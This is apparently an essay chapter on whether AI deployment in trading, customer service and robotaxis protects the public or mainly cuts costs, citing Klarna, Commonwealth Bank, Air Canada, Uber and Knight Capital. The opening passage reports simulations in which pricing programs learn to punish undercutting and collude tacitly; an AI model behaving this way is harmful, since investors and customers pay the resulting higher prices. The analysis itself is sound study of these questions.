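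In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. The objection is fair, and it matters for any law that requires an agreement. It matters less to investors, who lose the same amount whether or not an agreement led the programs to trade less aggressively.

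Real trading programs may not behave this way. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) studied a related problem by simulating two sellers that set prices for their products. In 36 per cent of the simulations, the programs learned to punish undercutting enough to make it unprofitable, and they could do so within 50,000 rounds. A shop that changed its prices once a day would take 137 years to complete that many rounds, but a trading program acting once a second would take about 14 hours. Real markets change constantly and have many more than two participants, which should make cooperation harder to learn.

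In its April 2025 *Comment Letter in Response to IOSCO's Report*, FIA told IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, that there was "no evidence" that existing standards were insufficient for AI. Simulations don't prove otherwise, since nobody has shown that learning programs behave the same way in a real market. But outsiders would struggle to find such evidence without knowing which programs were trading, just as they couldn't see the London races until they had the failed messages. FIA also asks regulators to focus on outcomes, not particular technologies. That is good advice here, because a rule about outcomes could cover unusually high profits even when there was no agreement.

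Learning programs could also make markets less stable if firms train them on similar data. The French market makers switched from buying to selling at about the same time because it was in each one's interest. A program that learns from its profits would learn to do the same, unless its owner or the exchange gave it an incentive not to.

### Ordinary days and bad minutes

Most investors are unlikely to be trading when liquidity fails. In the French data, a given company's shares spent only about seven minutes of 2013 in the kind of widespread fall that made market makers sell. An investor who placed an order at a random time had roughly a one in 19,000 chance of landing in such a fall, but would pay the spread on every order. A household saving for retirement in large companies' shares therefore gains more from cheap trading on ordinary days than it loses when liquidity fails, and the industry's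 claim about spreads should be discounted only slightly.

The investors who most need steady markets are those who have to sell when everyone else is selling, such as a fund whose clients are all withdrawing their money, or an investor who borrowed to buy shares and must repay the loan when their price drops. The average spread is a poor guide to their trading costs, because they trade most when spreads are least likely to be average. A widespread crash can also hurt people who never placed an order, for example by forcing a bank or pension fund to sell other assets at a loss.

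The promise of liquidity in all conditions therefore deserves much less trust than the promise of narrow spreads. It could become more credible if exchanges paid market makers more for staying in the market during a widespread fall and less for quoting prices when markets are quiet. In Paris in 2013, the firms collected most of their reward in quiet periods, and it made commercial sense for them to let others provide liquidity in turbulent ones.

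## Does AI customer service protect customers or mainly cut costs?

Researchers can count robotaxi crashes in federal records and reconstruct trading races from an exchange's messages, but customer service has no comparable public record. A bank knows how many people used its chatbot, but often only the customers know whether the answer was right or how many hours they lost. Companies mostly publish figures on speed and cost, which are easier for them to measure.

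### What companies tell customers and investors

Companies usually say they automate customer service to catch fraud, offer help at all hours, give consistent answers that follow the rules, and shorten waits. Of these, only fraud detection is always about safety. Round-the-clock service protects someone who loses a bank card at three in the morning, but for someone tracking a parcel it is just convenient. Consistency protects customers only if the answers are right, because a chatbot with the wrong refund policy will misinform everyone who asks about refunds.

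Klarna, a Swedish bank that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, mostly promises convenience. In early 2024 it launched an AI assistant with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page promoting the partnership, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their inquiries in under two minutes instead of 11, made 25 per cent fewer repeat inquiries and were as satisfied as they were with human agents. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, promised customers "superior experiences" and investors "better returns" in the same sentence.

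The closest thing to a safety claim on that page is that the assistant fosters "healthy financial habits", and no figure supports it. Klarna also has a commercial reason to encourage spending. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 22.0 billion kronor of commission, mainly fees that merchants pay for help winning more and larger sales. *From returns to restaurant bookings* (Klarna, November 2026) announces an assistant that finds a product, buys it and lets the customer pay after it arrives. An assistant that talked people out of purchases they couldn't afford might protect them better, but Klarna would earn less commission. Klarna does have some reason to restrain customers' spending, since its credit losses came to 7.9 billion kronor in 2025.

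In its statements to investors, Klarna concentrates on cost. CX Dive (2025), a trade publication, reports that Klarna's customer service cost per transaction fell from 32 cents in early 2023 to 19 cents two years later. A later CX Dive article reports that by November 2025 the AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna told investors that its headcount had fallen by 49 per cent since 2022. That figure is little evidence about customer service, because Klarna outsources the work (Fortune, 2024), so the agents the assistant replaced probably worked mostly for other companies.

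Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, has a better claim to be protecting people. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that handles more than two million conversations a month. A bot answers simple questions, fraud disputes follow a fixed procedure, and customers whose language suggests they are vulnerable go to a human specialist. The design is sensible, and a bank that cared only about cost would probably pay for fewer specialists. But the bank's headline result was that customers resolved about 84.6 per cent of self-service messaging interactions within the messaging channel in May 2026. That figure doesn't measure how many vulnerable customers the system failed to recognise.

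### How containment can rise while service gets worse

The bank's 84.6 per cent resembles a containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human agent, whether or not the problem was solved. Companies want this rate to rise because each contained contact saves an agent's time. Whether a higher rate is good for customers depends on how the company decides that a problem is resolved. If it treats a problem as resolved when it hears nothing more from the customer, it counts customers who gave up along with those who got an answer.

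Suppose 1,000 customers contact a bank, and each starts with a chatbot that costs the bank 50 cents per conversation. Those who go on to a human agent cost the bank another $5 each. The bank then hides the button for reaching an agent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts that end with the chatbot | 600 | 800 |
| Problems the chatbot solves | 480 | 520 |
| Contacts that reach an agent | 400 | 200 |
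| Problems agents solve | 360 | 180 |
| Containment rate | 60% | 80% |
| Share of all problems solved | 84% | 70% |
| Cost to the bank | $2,500 | $1,500 |

The bank saves $1,000, but 140 more customers are left with an unsolved problem. If each loses an hour worth $20, they lose $2,800 in total, nearly three times what the bank saves. The bank's accounts don't include those lost hours, and its cost per solved problem falls from $2.98 to $2.14, so even a manager who tracked that figure would think the change had worked.

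Some of the 140 will contact the bank again, which costs it money. A fall in repeat inquiries, like the one Klarna reported, is therefore better evidence of good service than a high containment rate. But repeat inquiries also fall when people give up. A better check would be to wait a week and then ask a random sample of customers, including those who closed the chat without a word, whether their problem was solved.

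Average times can mislead too, because chatbots tend to get the easy questions. Suppose two-thirds of Klarna's customers used to ask easy questions, which human agents answered in two minutes, and the rest had problems that took 29. The average would have been 11 minutes (2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 29). If a chatbot then took over the easy questions and answered them just as quickly, its average would be two minutes. Klarna could report the same improvement from 11 minutes to two, although nobody had got help any sooner.

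Klarna's real improvement is probably larger than that, since a chatbot has no queue. But Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive that the assistant was handling common, simple requests. She thought this was also why satisfaction had stayed steady.

### Klarna's partial return to human agents

In May 2025 Klarna said that it was hiring customer service staff again and wanted customers always to be able to speak to a human. That September, just before the company's shares began trading in New York, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna might have gone too far in using AI to cut costs at the expense of service and better products, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). He said that the company had "over indexed a little bit" and had spent six months correcting course.

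A chief executive has little reason to invent a weakness just before a share sale, so this admission deserves more trust than the praise of 2024. It also casts doubt on Klarna's satisfaction scores, which the company said had been steady all along. If service did suffer, the scores did not reflect it. The change of course also made commercial sense. Siemiatkowski told Reuters that investors would look for growth and for what Klarna offered its customers.

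Klarna gave customers an easier way to reach a person but kept most of the automation and the savings. Its AI assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries in May 2025, the same share as in its first month, and by November it was doing more work than before.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quotes a spokesman saying that technology was making it "easier and faster for customers to get help", which is a claim about convenience rather than safety. The bank also claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

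Even if this was true, it didn't justify cutting 45 jobs. The contact centre had about 2,400 staff and took about 50,000 calls a day, or 350,000 a week, which is roughly 146 calls a week for each employee. At that rate, 2,000 fewer calls a week would save the work of about 14 people, or about 19 if all the calls came on weekdays. These estimates are rough because the call and staff numbers come from different dates, but they are probably too high, since bots tend to take the shortest calls.

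Calls were in fact rising. Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, a statement from the bank's staff union, describes managers offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union accused the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes and took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the redundancies. It told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and should have been more thorough. It apologised to the 45 workers and let them choose to stay, move to another job or leave with a payment.

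The union had jobs to protect, but it was right about the calls. If the cuts had gone ahead, the bank would have saved 45 salaries while its customers waited longer on the phone. Customers could not have known this in advance, and the staff knew only because they answered the calls.

The bank has continued to cut jobs in other areas. The union counts more than 1,000 jobs cut in 2026, many of them in technology, although the bank says over 500 of the people affected moved to other roles (Information Age, *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts*, 2026). After introducing AI, the bank also scaled back an arrangement with an offshore contractor, which eliminated hundreds of jobs that never appeared in its own redundancy figures (HCAMag, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, 2026). In November 2026, the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced a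 two-day parliamentary hearing on such job cuts (AAP, *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts*, 2026).

### Who pays for a wrong answer

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. This was not the airline's policy. Moffatt paid C$1,630 for two flights, applied within a week and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

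In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also held that customers did not have to check one page of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

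The ruling gives companies a reason to correct their chatbots, but it doesn't bind other courts, and few customers are as persistent as Moffatt, who waited 15 months for a decision. If a chatbot's mistake costs 100 passengers C$650 each and five of them pursue their claims to the end, the passengers would lose C$65,000 and the airline would pay out about C$4,060.

The case is weaker evidence that software gives worse answers than people. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and in 2022 the chatbot may have been following a script. Moffatt also phoned a human representative before the trip, and nothing in the evidence suggests that the representative corrected the mistake.

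A wrong answer can do much more harm when the customer is ill. In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, told its helpline staff that it would close the helpline, days after they had won a union election. It planned to offer people a chatbot called Tessa, among other resources. The charity denied that the union was the reason, citing long waits and the legal risk of answering more and more people in crisis. Although it had no shareholders, it stood to save on salaries and reduce its liability.

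Tessa had better evidence behind it than most customer service chatbots. In a randomised trial of 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. But researchers had tested a scripted program for preventing eating disorders, not a substitute for a helpline, and the company running Tessa had since added generative AI. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had recommended counting calories and losing one to two pounds a week. The charity took it offline within days.

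The trial result was sound, but it applied to different software doing a different job. The charity's evidence of safety came from conditions that no longer applied, like a robotaxi company's good record in dry cities after it expands to rainy ones.

### AI that helps agents and AI that replaces them

The best evidence that AI improves customer service comes from a company that kept its human agents. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Since some agents got the assistant months before others, the economists could compare the two groups over the same period. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the average agent resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour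 with the assistant.

New and less skilled agents gained the most speed, about a third. The most experienced agents gained little, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant was trained on conversations handled by good agents, so beginners had more to learn from it.

A company can use this 14 per cent gain to help more people or to handle the same number of problems with 12 per cent fewer agents (1 − 1/1.14). The study's results don't support one choice over the other, but they give little support for removing the agents altogether, because agents decided which of the AI's suggestions a customer saw.

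Evidence on fully replacing human agents is weaker. Qualtrics, which sells software for collecting customer feedback, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 2025. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, a failure rate almost four times as high as for AI in general. The survey didn't compare chatbots with human agents, who also fail, and AI models have become much more capable since then.

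A company could settle the question for its own customers by randomly assigning some of them to a human agent and later asking everyone whether their problem was solved. At Commonwealth Bank, 1 per cent of a month's conversations would provide 20,000 cases. Neither the bank nor Klarna reported such a test with its headline figures. For most automated customer service, the evidence supports claims of lower costs and quicker answers to easy questions, but there is little evidence so far that it protects customers better than human agents do.

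### Fraud prevented and fraud enabled

The safety claim is much stronger for fraud detection, although most of that work doesn't involve chatbots. The software runs in the background, compares each payment with the customer's usual habits and holds any that look suspicious. Stopping a fraud protects the customer and also saves the bank money if it would otherwise have to refund the loss.

In November 2024 Commonwealth Bank said that its customers' losses to scams had fallen by half, and gave AI part of the credit. Scam losses across Australia also fell in 2024, by 26 per cent to about A$2.0 billion, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre, a government body. If the bank's customers would otherwise have followed the national trend, about half of the improvement was particular to the bank, and AI was one of several measures behind that half. The two periods don't match exactly, but even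 half of the improvement would be a substantial benefit.

AI can also help criminals get past automated identity checks in customer service. In 2023 the reporter Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his voice to get into his account through the automated phone line of Lloyds Bank in Britain, which accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity. This single demonstration doesn't show how often thieves succeed, but it revealed a weakness in a system the bank had presented as a security measure.

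Slow service can make a fraud worse even if the software played no part in the fraud. If a thief is taking $200 from an account every ten minutes, a customer who spends half an hour trying to get past a chatbot loses another $600. That customer's safety depends on reaching a person quickly, so a high containment rate, which means the chatbot passes few customers to staff, is dangerous for them.

### Where the savings go

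Companies that run call centres for others expect large savings. TP, one of the biggest, wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reports both figures.

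Employment has fallen much less than those targets might suggest. Revelio Labs finds that the world's call centres employ 5.3 per cent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023, after eight consecutive quarters of year-on-year decline. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. More persuasive evidence comes from middle-income countries, where call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while the others kept growing.

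Workers who leave call centres seldom benefit. In middle-income countries, only 10.8 per cent of those who move to another job get better-paid work in fields such as technical support and software. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

The trend isn't uniform. Fortune reports that call-centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million. Most of those years came before the global peak, so both findings can be right. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune that AI may even help move work abroad by lowering language barriers.

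*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses US payroll records to study jobs exposed to AI, including customer service. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in those jobs fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting it.

Customers may eventually receive some of the savings through lower prices, as Siemiatkowski promised in 2024. Klarna has said it spent part of its savings on higher wages. Mukherjee, covering the company's results for Reuters in early 2026, reported that average pay had risen by 60 per cent since 2022. So the remaining employees have gained from automation, but Klarna has given no comparable figure for its customers.

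### The right to reach a human

American customers have no general right to speak to a person. In a 2023 report on chatbots, the CFPB warned banks that they could break existing law if a chatbot gave wrong information or failed to recognise a dispute, but the report created no new duties. In August 2024 the Biden administration announced plans for a CFPB rule that would let bank customers reach a human by pressing a single button. The bureau had not issued the rule when Biden left office in January 2025.

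The bureau then changed its priorities, and Klarna's annual report describes more regulatory action by individual states as a result. The laws behind the chatbot report still apply. For example, a bank must investigate a payment that a customer reports as unauthorised, whether the customer tells a person or a chatbot. But customers depend more on their own persistence when the federal regulator is less active.

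The proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act would make companies disclose their use of AI and transfer callers to a human in the United States on request. It would also penalise companies that move call centres abroad. According to HCAMag, neither this bill nor a related one in the House had reached a vote by mid-2026. The bill addresses the interests of both customers and American workers, which are not always the same. A customer with a frozen account needs someone who can unfreeze it, whichever country that person works in.

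Since June 2026, people in the European Union who buy financial services online have had the right to ask for a human if the seller uses a chatbot or a similar tool. Once they have signed a contract, the right applies only "in justified cases", although that is when most people discover a wrong charge or lose access to their money.

Spain passed a broader law in December 2025 and gave companies a year to comply. Large companies and providers of basic services can't rely on automated answering alone, and when a caller asks for a person, they must generally connect one within three minutes. Without a time limit, a company could obey the law with a single agent and an hour-long queue. Even with the limit, a company could hire agents who have no power to cancel a fee or release a payment, and they would be little more use to the customer than the chatbot.

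## When does profit lead companies to spend more on safety, and when less?

A company that cares only about profit will pay for a safety measure if it expects an accident to cost it more than the measure does. Its spending depends on how much of the cost of an accident it would bear. A bank can lose almost nothing when its chatbot misleads thousands of customers, while a robotaxi company can have to take its whole test fleet off the road after a single death.

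### The value of preventing an accident

Suppose a safety measure costs c and lowers the probability of an accident by Δp. The accident would cause harm worth H, and the company would pay a share s of it through compensation, fines and damage to its own property. The company would also lose business worth B. It gains from the measure when

c < Δp(sH + B).

The public, including the company, gains when c < ΔpH. This condition omits B because most of the business one company loses goes to its rivals.

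For example, a robotaxi company could spend $600,000 on sensors that lower the probability of a $100 million accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. That reduction is worth $1 million to the public (0.01 × $100 million). A company that would pay for half the harm and lose no business saves only $500,000, so it doesn't buy the sensors. If the accident would also destroy a business worth $1 billion, the sensors save the company $10.5 million and it buys them. It would buy them if it stood to lose any more than $10 million of business.

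A company with $1 billion to lose may even be too cautious. It would pay up to $10.5 million for sensors worth $1 million to the public. It might also keep its cars off roads where they would crash less than human drivers do, because nobody blames it for the crashes human drivers continue to have there.

Customers can only punish accidents they hear about, so a large B also makes concealment valuable. Buying the sensors halves the number of accidents and saves the company $10.5 million. Keeping half its accidents secret would save it almost as much (0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $10 million), and might only require leaving a paragraph out of a report. If the company can hide half its accidents, the sensors are worth only $5.5 million to it, because half the accidents they prevent would have stayed secret and lost it no business.

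Penalties for concealment have to be very large to offset the money a company can save by hiding an accident. If half of all cover-ups fail and a successful one saves $1 billion, the extra penalty for a failed one must exceed $1 billion. Losing a permit can cost that much, as it did for Cruise after its 2023 crash.

### Who pays for the harm

Liability law largely determines how much of the harm a company causes it has to pay for. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if a court finds that it took too little care.

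Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because the victim can't collect the rest. Similarly, a robotaxi start-up with $40 million would value the sensors at only $400,000 under strict liability (0.01 × $40 million) and would not buy them, even though it is legally liable for the full $100 million.

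Shavell shows that a negligence rule works better for companies like this. Suppose a court would consider a fleet without the sensors negligent. Without them, the start-up has a 2 per cent chance of losing $40 million, an expected cost of $800,000. Buying them for $600,000 removes that cost, because the start-up then owes nothing even if an accident happens.

The rule has two drawbacks. A careful company pays nothing for the accidents it still causes, so it may run too many cars. The court also has to know which precautions the company should have taken, which is easier to judge for worn brakes than for a prediction algorithm.

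Companies can also borrow in ways that limit how much accident victims can collect from them. Che and Spier (2005) studied an entrepreneur who borrows from lenders who must be repaid before accident victims. If a start-up has $40 million and owes these lenders $30 million, victims can collect only $10 million. They found that entrepreneurs will borrow too much in this way and take less care as a result.

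Insurance can restore the incentive if the insurer can see what the company does. Suppose the law requires the start-up to insure against the full $100 million. If the insurer can check for the sensors, it will charge about $1 million less when the company has them, so the company buys them. If it can't check, it will charge the same either way, and the company saves nothing by being careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they can't. He also warns that such requirements can keep companies with few assets out of an activity, including some that would have benefited the public. For robotaxis, an insurer can easily verify that a car has a particular camera, but not that a supervisor reviews what the camera records.

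Even a company that can pay in full may have too little reason to take care when two driverless cars collide. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines two passengers who each lose $25,000 in such a crash. Under strict liability, each car's manufacturer pays the other car's passenger for their loss and recovers the money by charging its own customers for each mile. Each passenger is compensated for their own $25,000 loss but pays $25,000 through these charges for the other's. Each therefore bears $25,000, the same as without liability, although the crash cost $50,000 in total.

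Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state instead. Each passenger would then bear their own $25,000 loss as well as the $25,000 in charges, and would have the right incentive to choose a safer car. Victims would have to rely on their own insurance, which may make the proposal hard to win support for. The proposal is also meant for a future in which nearly every car drives itself. When a robotaxi hits a pedestrian today, the company pays and gets nothing back, so ordinary liability gives it a much better incentive.

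Heavier liability doesn't always make the public safer. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) call manufacturers' concerns about liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment of driverless cars, and think those concerns are justified. If robotaxi companies pay for all the harm they cause while human drivers pay for only part of theirs, the law could discourage robotaxis even if they are safer. Waymo has since built a fleet of thousands anyway, but fear of liability may matter more to companies without a parent as rich as Alphabet.

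### What the company could lose

A regulator that issues licences can make carelessness expensive before anyone gets hurt. California took away Waymo's freeway routes in November 2026 even though none of the eight closed-lane incidents in the company's recall that month had injured anyone. Liability law could not have penalised Waymo for those incidents, because there was no victim to compensate.

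Companies have less incentive to spend on safety when they share a reputation. Suppose an accident frightens customers away from all robotaxis and costs five equally large companies $40 million between them. The company that caused it loses only $8 million of business. If it also pays for half of the $100 million harm, the sensors are worth $580,000 to it and it doesn't buy them. If customers had deserted that company alone, it would have lost the whole $40 million, and the sensors would have been worth $900,000. After Cruise's crash, most of the backlash fell on Cruise, which strengthened the incentive to spend on safety.

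A race to be first can cancel out even a very large B. Suppose installing the sensors delays a launch by a month, which reduces the company's chance of being first in a new market by five percentage points. If being first is worth $200 million, the delay costs $10 million and brings the total cost of the sensors to $10.6 million. That is slightly more than the $10.5 million they save a company with a $1 billion business, so the company launches without them.

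If every company had to install the sensors, none would lose its place, and the cost would fall back to $600,000. Companies in a race may therefore want a rule requiring what they would not do voluntarily. Trading firms face a similar problem with speed, since all of them would be better off if they all spent less on it.

### Uber's fatal test drive

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It reclassified her several times as a vehicle, a bicyclist or something else, and each time it disregarded her previous positions. It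 also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, Uber relied on the human operator to take over, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

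The NTSB concluded that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision had contributed. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced.

Uber had given up several protections that might have saved her. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and ran both systems. Each car had originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more test cars on the road. It also had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the videos, although occasional checks had already caught 18 operators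 breaking its phone policy.

The second operator's wages suggest how the decision may have looked commercially. If each of the 40 cars in Tempe ran for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, a second person paid $20 an hour would have cost about $3.8 million a year across the fleet. If a death would have cost Uber only $10 million in compensation, the second operators would have had to lower the yearly probability of a death by 38 percentage points to pay for themselves. If a death also put a $1 billion program at risk, a reduction of 0.4 points would have been enough.

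A reduction of that size was quite plausible. The test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in 18 months, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor, but in one an operator had to take control to avoid a head-on collision.

The lost business did matter. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* does not give a sum). It also stopped all testing on public roads for nine months and closed its Tempe operation, which had employed 254 vehicle operators. In late 2019 it was still limiting itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour.

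So Uber probably had a good commercial reason to keep the second operator and didn't act on it. Nobody may have worked out how large the danger was. The NTSB's findings fit this explanation better than the alternative, that managers saw the danger and accepted it because they wanted to test more cars sooner. Uber's automated driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no manager responsible only for assessing the risk of its tests. Uber had given nobody the job of estimating Δp, which the formula assumes a company knows.

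NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). A company that put profit first but had estimated its risks properly might still have kept two people in each car. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, created a separate safety department and installed a system that sounds a chime when an operator looks away from the road.

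### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital had an even stronger incentive to be careful than Uber, because it would pay for a trading error immediately and with its own money. In 2012 it handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August that year, a software error cost it $440 million by its own initial estimate (Popper 2012, New York Times). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later put the loss at more than $460 million.

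Knight had written new software for a program that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that morning. The software reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new software to seven of the eight servers that sent out orders but missed the eighth. When customers' orders reached that server, the switch turned on the old function instead.

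That function should have stopped buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades without testing whether the function still worked, so the server kept sending orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how 212 customer orders turned into four million trades in 45 minutes. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began sending excess orders too.

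Cheap precautions could have prevented this. The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have noticed that a server had been missed. Even at $1,000, the check would have paid for itself if it lowered the probability of a $460 million loss by one in 460,000. Knight's computers also sent staff 97 emails before the market opened that morning, pointing to an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

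The harm to the company went far beyond the money it lost. Its shares fell by about three-quarters in two days, AP reported. To survive, it took $400 million from a group of investors who could convert their stake into 73 per cent of the company, according to Times Colonist's *Knight given lifeline after stock glitch*. *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012) reports that volume on one of its trading systems fell by 44 per cent that month. The $12 million penalty that the SEC (2013) announced a year later was small by comparison.

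Knight's incentive to spend on safety was probably stronger than the public interest required. Much of the $460 million Knight lost went to the traders on the other side of its mistaken orders, so the public as a whole lost less than Knight did. Some investors still got bad prices. The shares of 37 companies moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in them.

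Competition may have added some pressure. The exchange had received approval for its program only four weeks earlier, and Gandel (2012) explains in *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* that the program was partly an attempt to take business from Knight. But Knight installed the software over several days, and checking eight servers would not have made it late. Competition better explains skipping months of testing than skipping such a short check.

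Knight's main failure, like Uber's, was that nobody had estimated the risk. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the real market. It fixed that desk's system without asking whether other systems could also send out wrong orders. Federal rules had required it to control such risks since July 2011, but in its reviews Knight mostly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the software that sent out orders went wrong.

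Companies that took the cheap precaution and had no accident don't appear in official investigations, so the Uber and Knight cases can't show how often the profit motive fails to make companies take precautions. They do show that it can fail even when a precaution is cheap and the company would bear most of the loss. That is a reason for regulators to require some basic checks even of companies with a great deal to lose.

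### Does spending on safety pay?

Waymo is the best example of a company that has spent heavily on precautions and prospered. It put expensive sensors on its cars and introduced freeway trips slowly. Tesla has taken the cheaper route of gradually improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone, which lets it sell software while owners still supervise the driving. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo dismissed this approach in August 2026 as a "false summit", though Waymo has an obvious interest in criticising it.

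Some of Waymo's gains seem to come from safety. It cited its crash record when it asked California for a wider permit, and riders in San Francisco have paid more for a Waymo than for an Uber. But some riders may be paying for privacy or novelty, and Alphabet's money helped Waymo survive years of losses that would have ruined most companies. Waymo's success is consistent with safety being profitable, but it doesn't show how much of the company's growth came from safety.

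Growth has also given Waymo more to lose from a bad accident. At its February 2026 valuation of $126 billion, an accident that reduced the company's value by 1 per cent would cost its owners $1.26 billion, more than almost any court would award. The hope of future profit behind that valuation also gives Waymo a reason to expand.

### How many people watch the cars

Outsiders can't easily compare what robotaxi companies spend on safety. Even a published budget would be hard to interpret, because an engineer who teaches a car to avoid cyclists is working on both safety and the product. The number of people available to help the cars is easier to compare, and companies have a clear financial reason to reduce it.

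Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty, which works out to one for every 43 cars based on figures in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, went from one assistant for every 20 cars to one for every 30 within about a year. GMT8 Press' *Pony.ai (PONY.US): The profitability behind Robotaxi starting to make a profit* lists this change among the company's falling costs, alongside cheaper sensors. Pony.ai hoped to have 3,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would require 100 assistants on duty at the new ratio instead of 150. Pony.ai executive Wang Haojun told Longport that fleet size and this ratio were the keys to growth.

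Fewer assistants per car can mean that the cars need less help. Waymo says that its assistants don't monitor the cars but respond to requests for help in ambiguous situations, and that a car can reject their advice, as Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports. If so, 70 people may be enough on an ordinary day.

The harder case is a day when many cars need help at once. Suppose a power cut leaves 500 cars needing two minutes of help each. With 70 assistants, the last cars would wait 14 minutes for help, perhaps in the middle of an intersection, and with 140 they would wait six. But on most days the extra 70 assistants would have little to do, so an executive looking for savings would notice them first.

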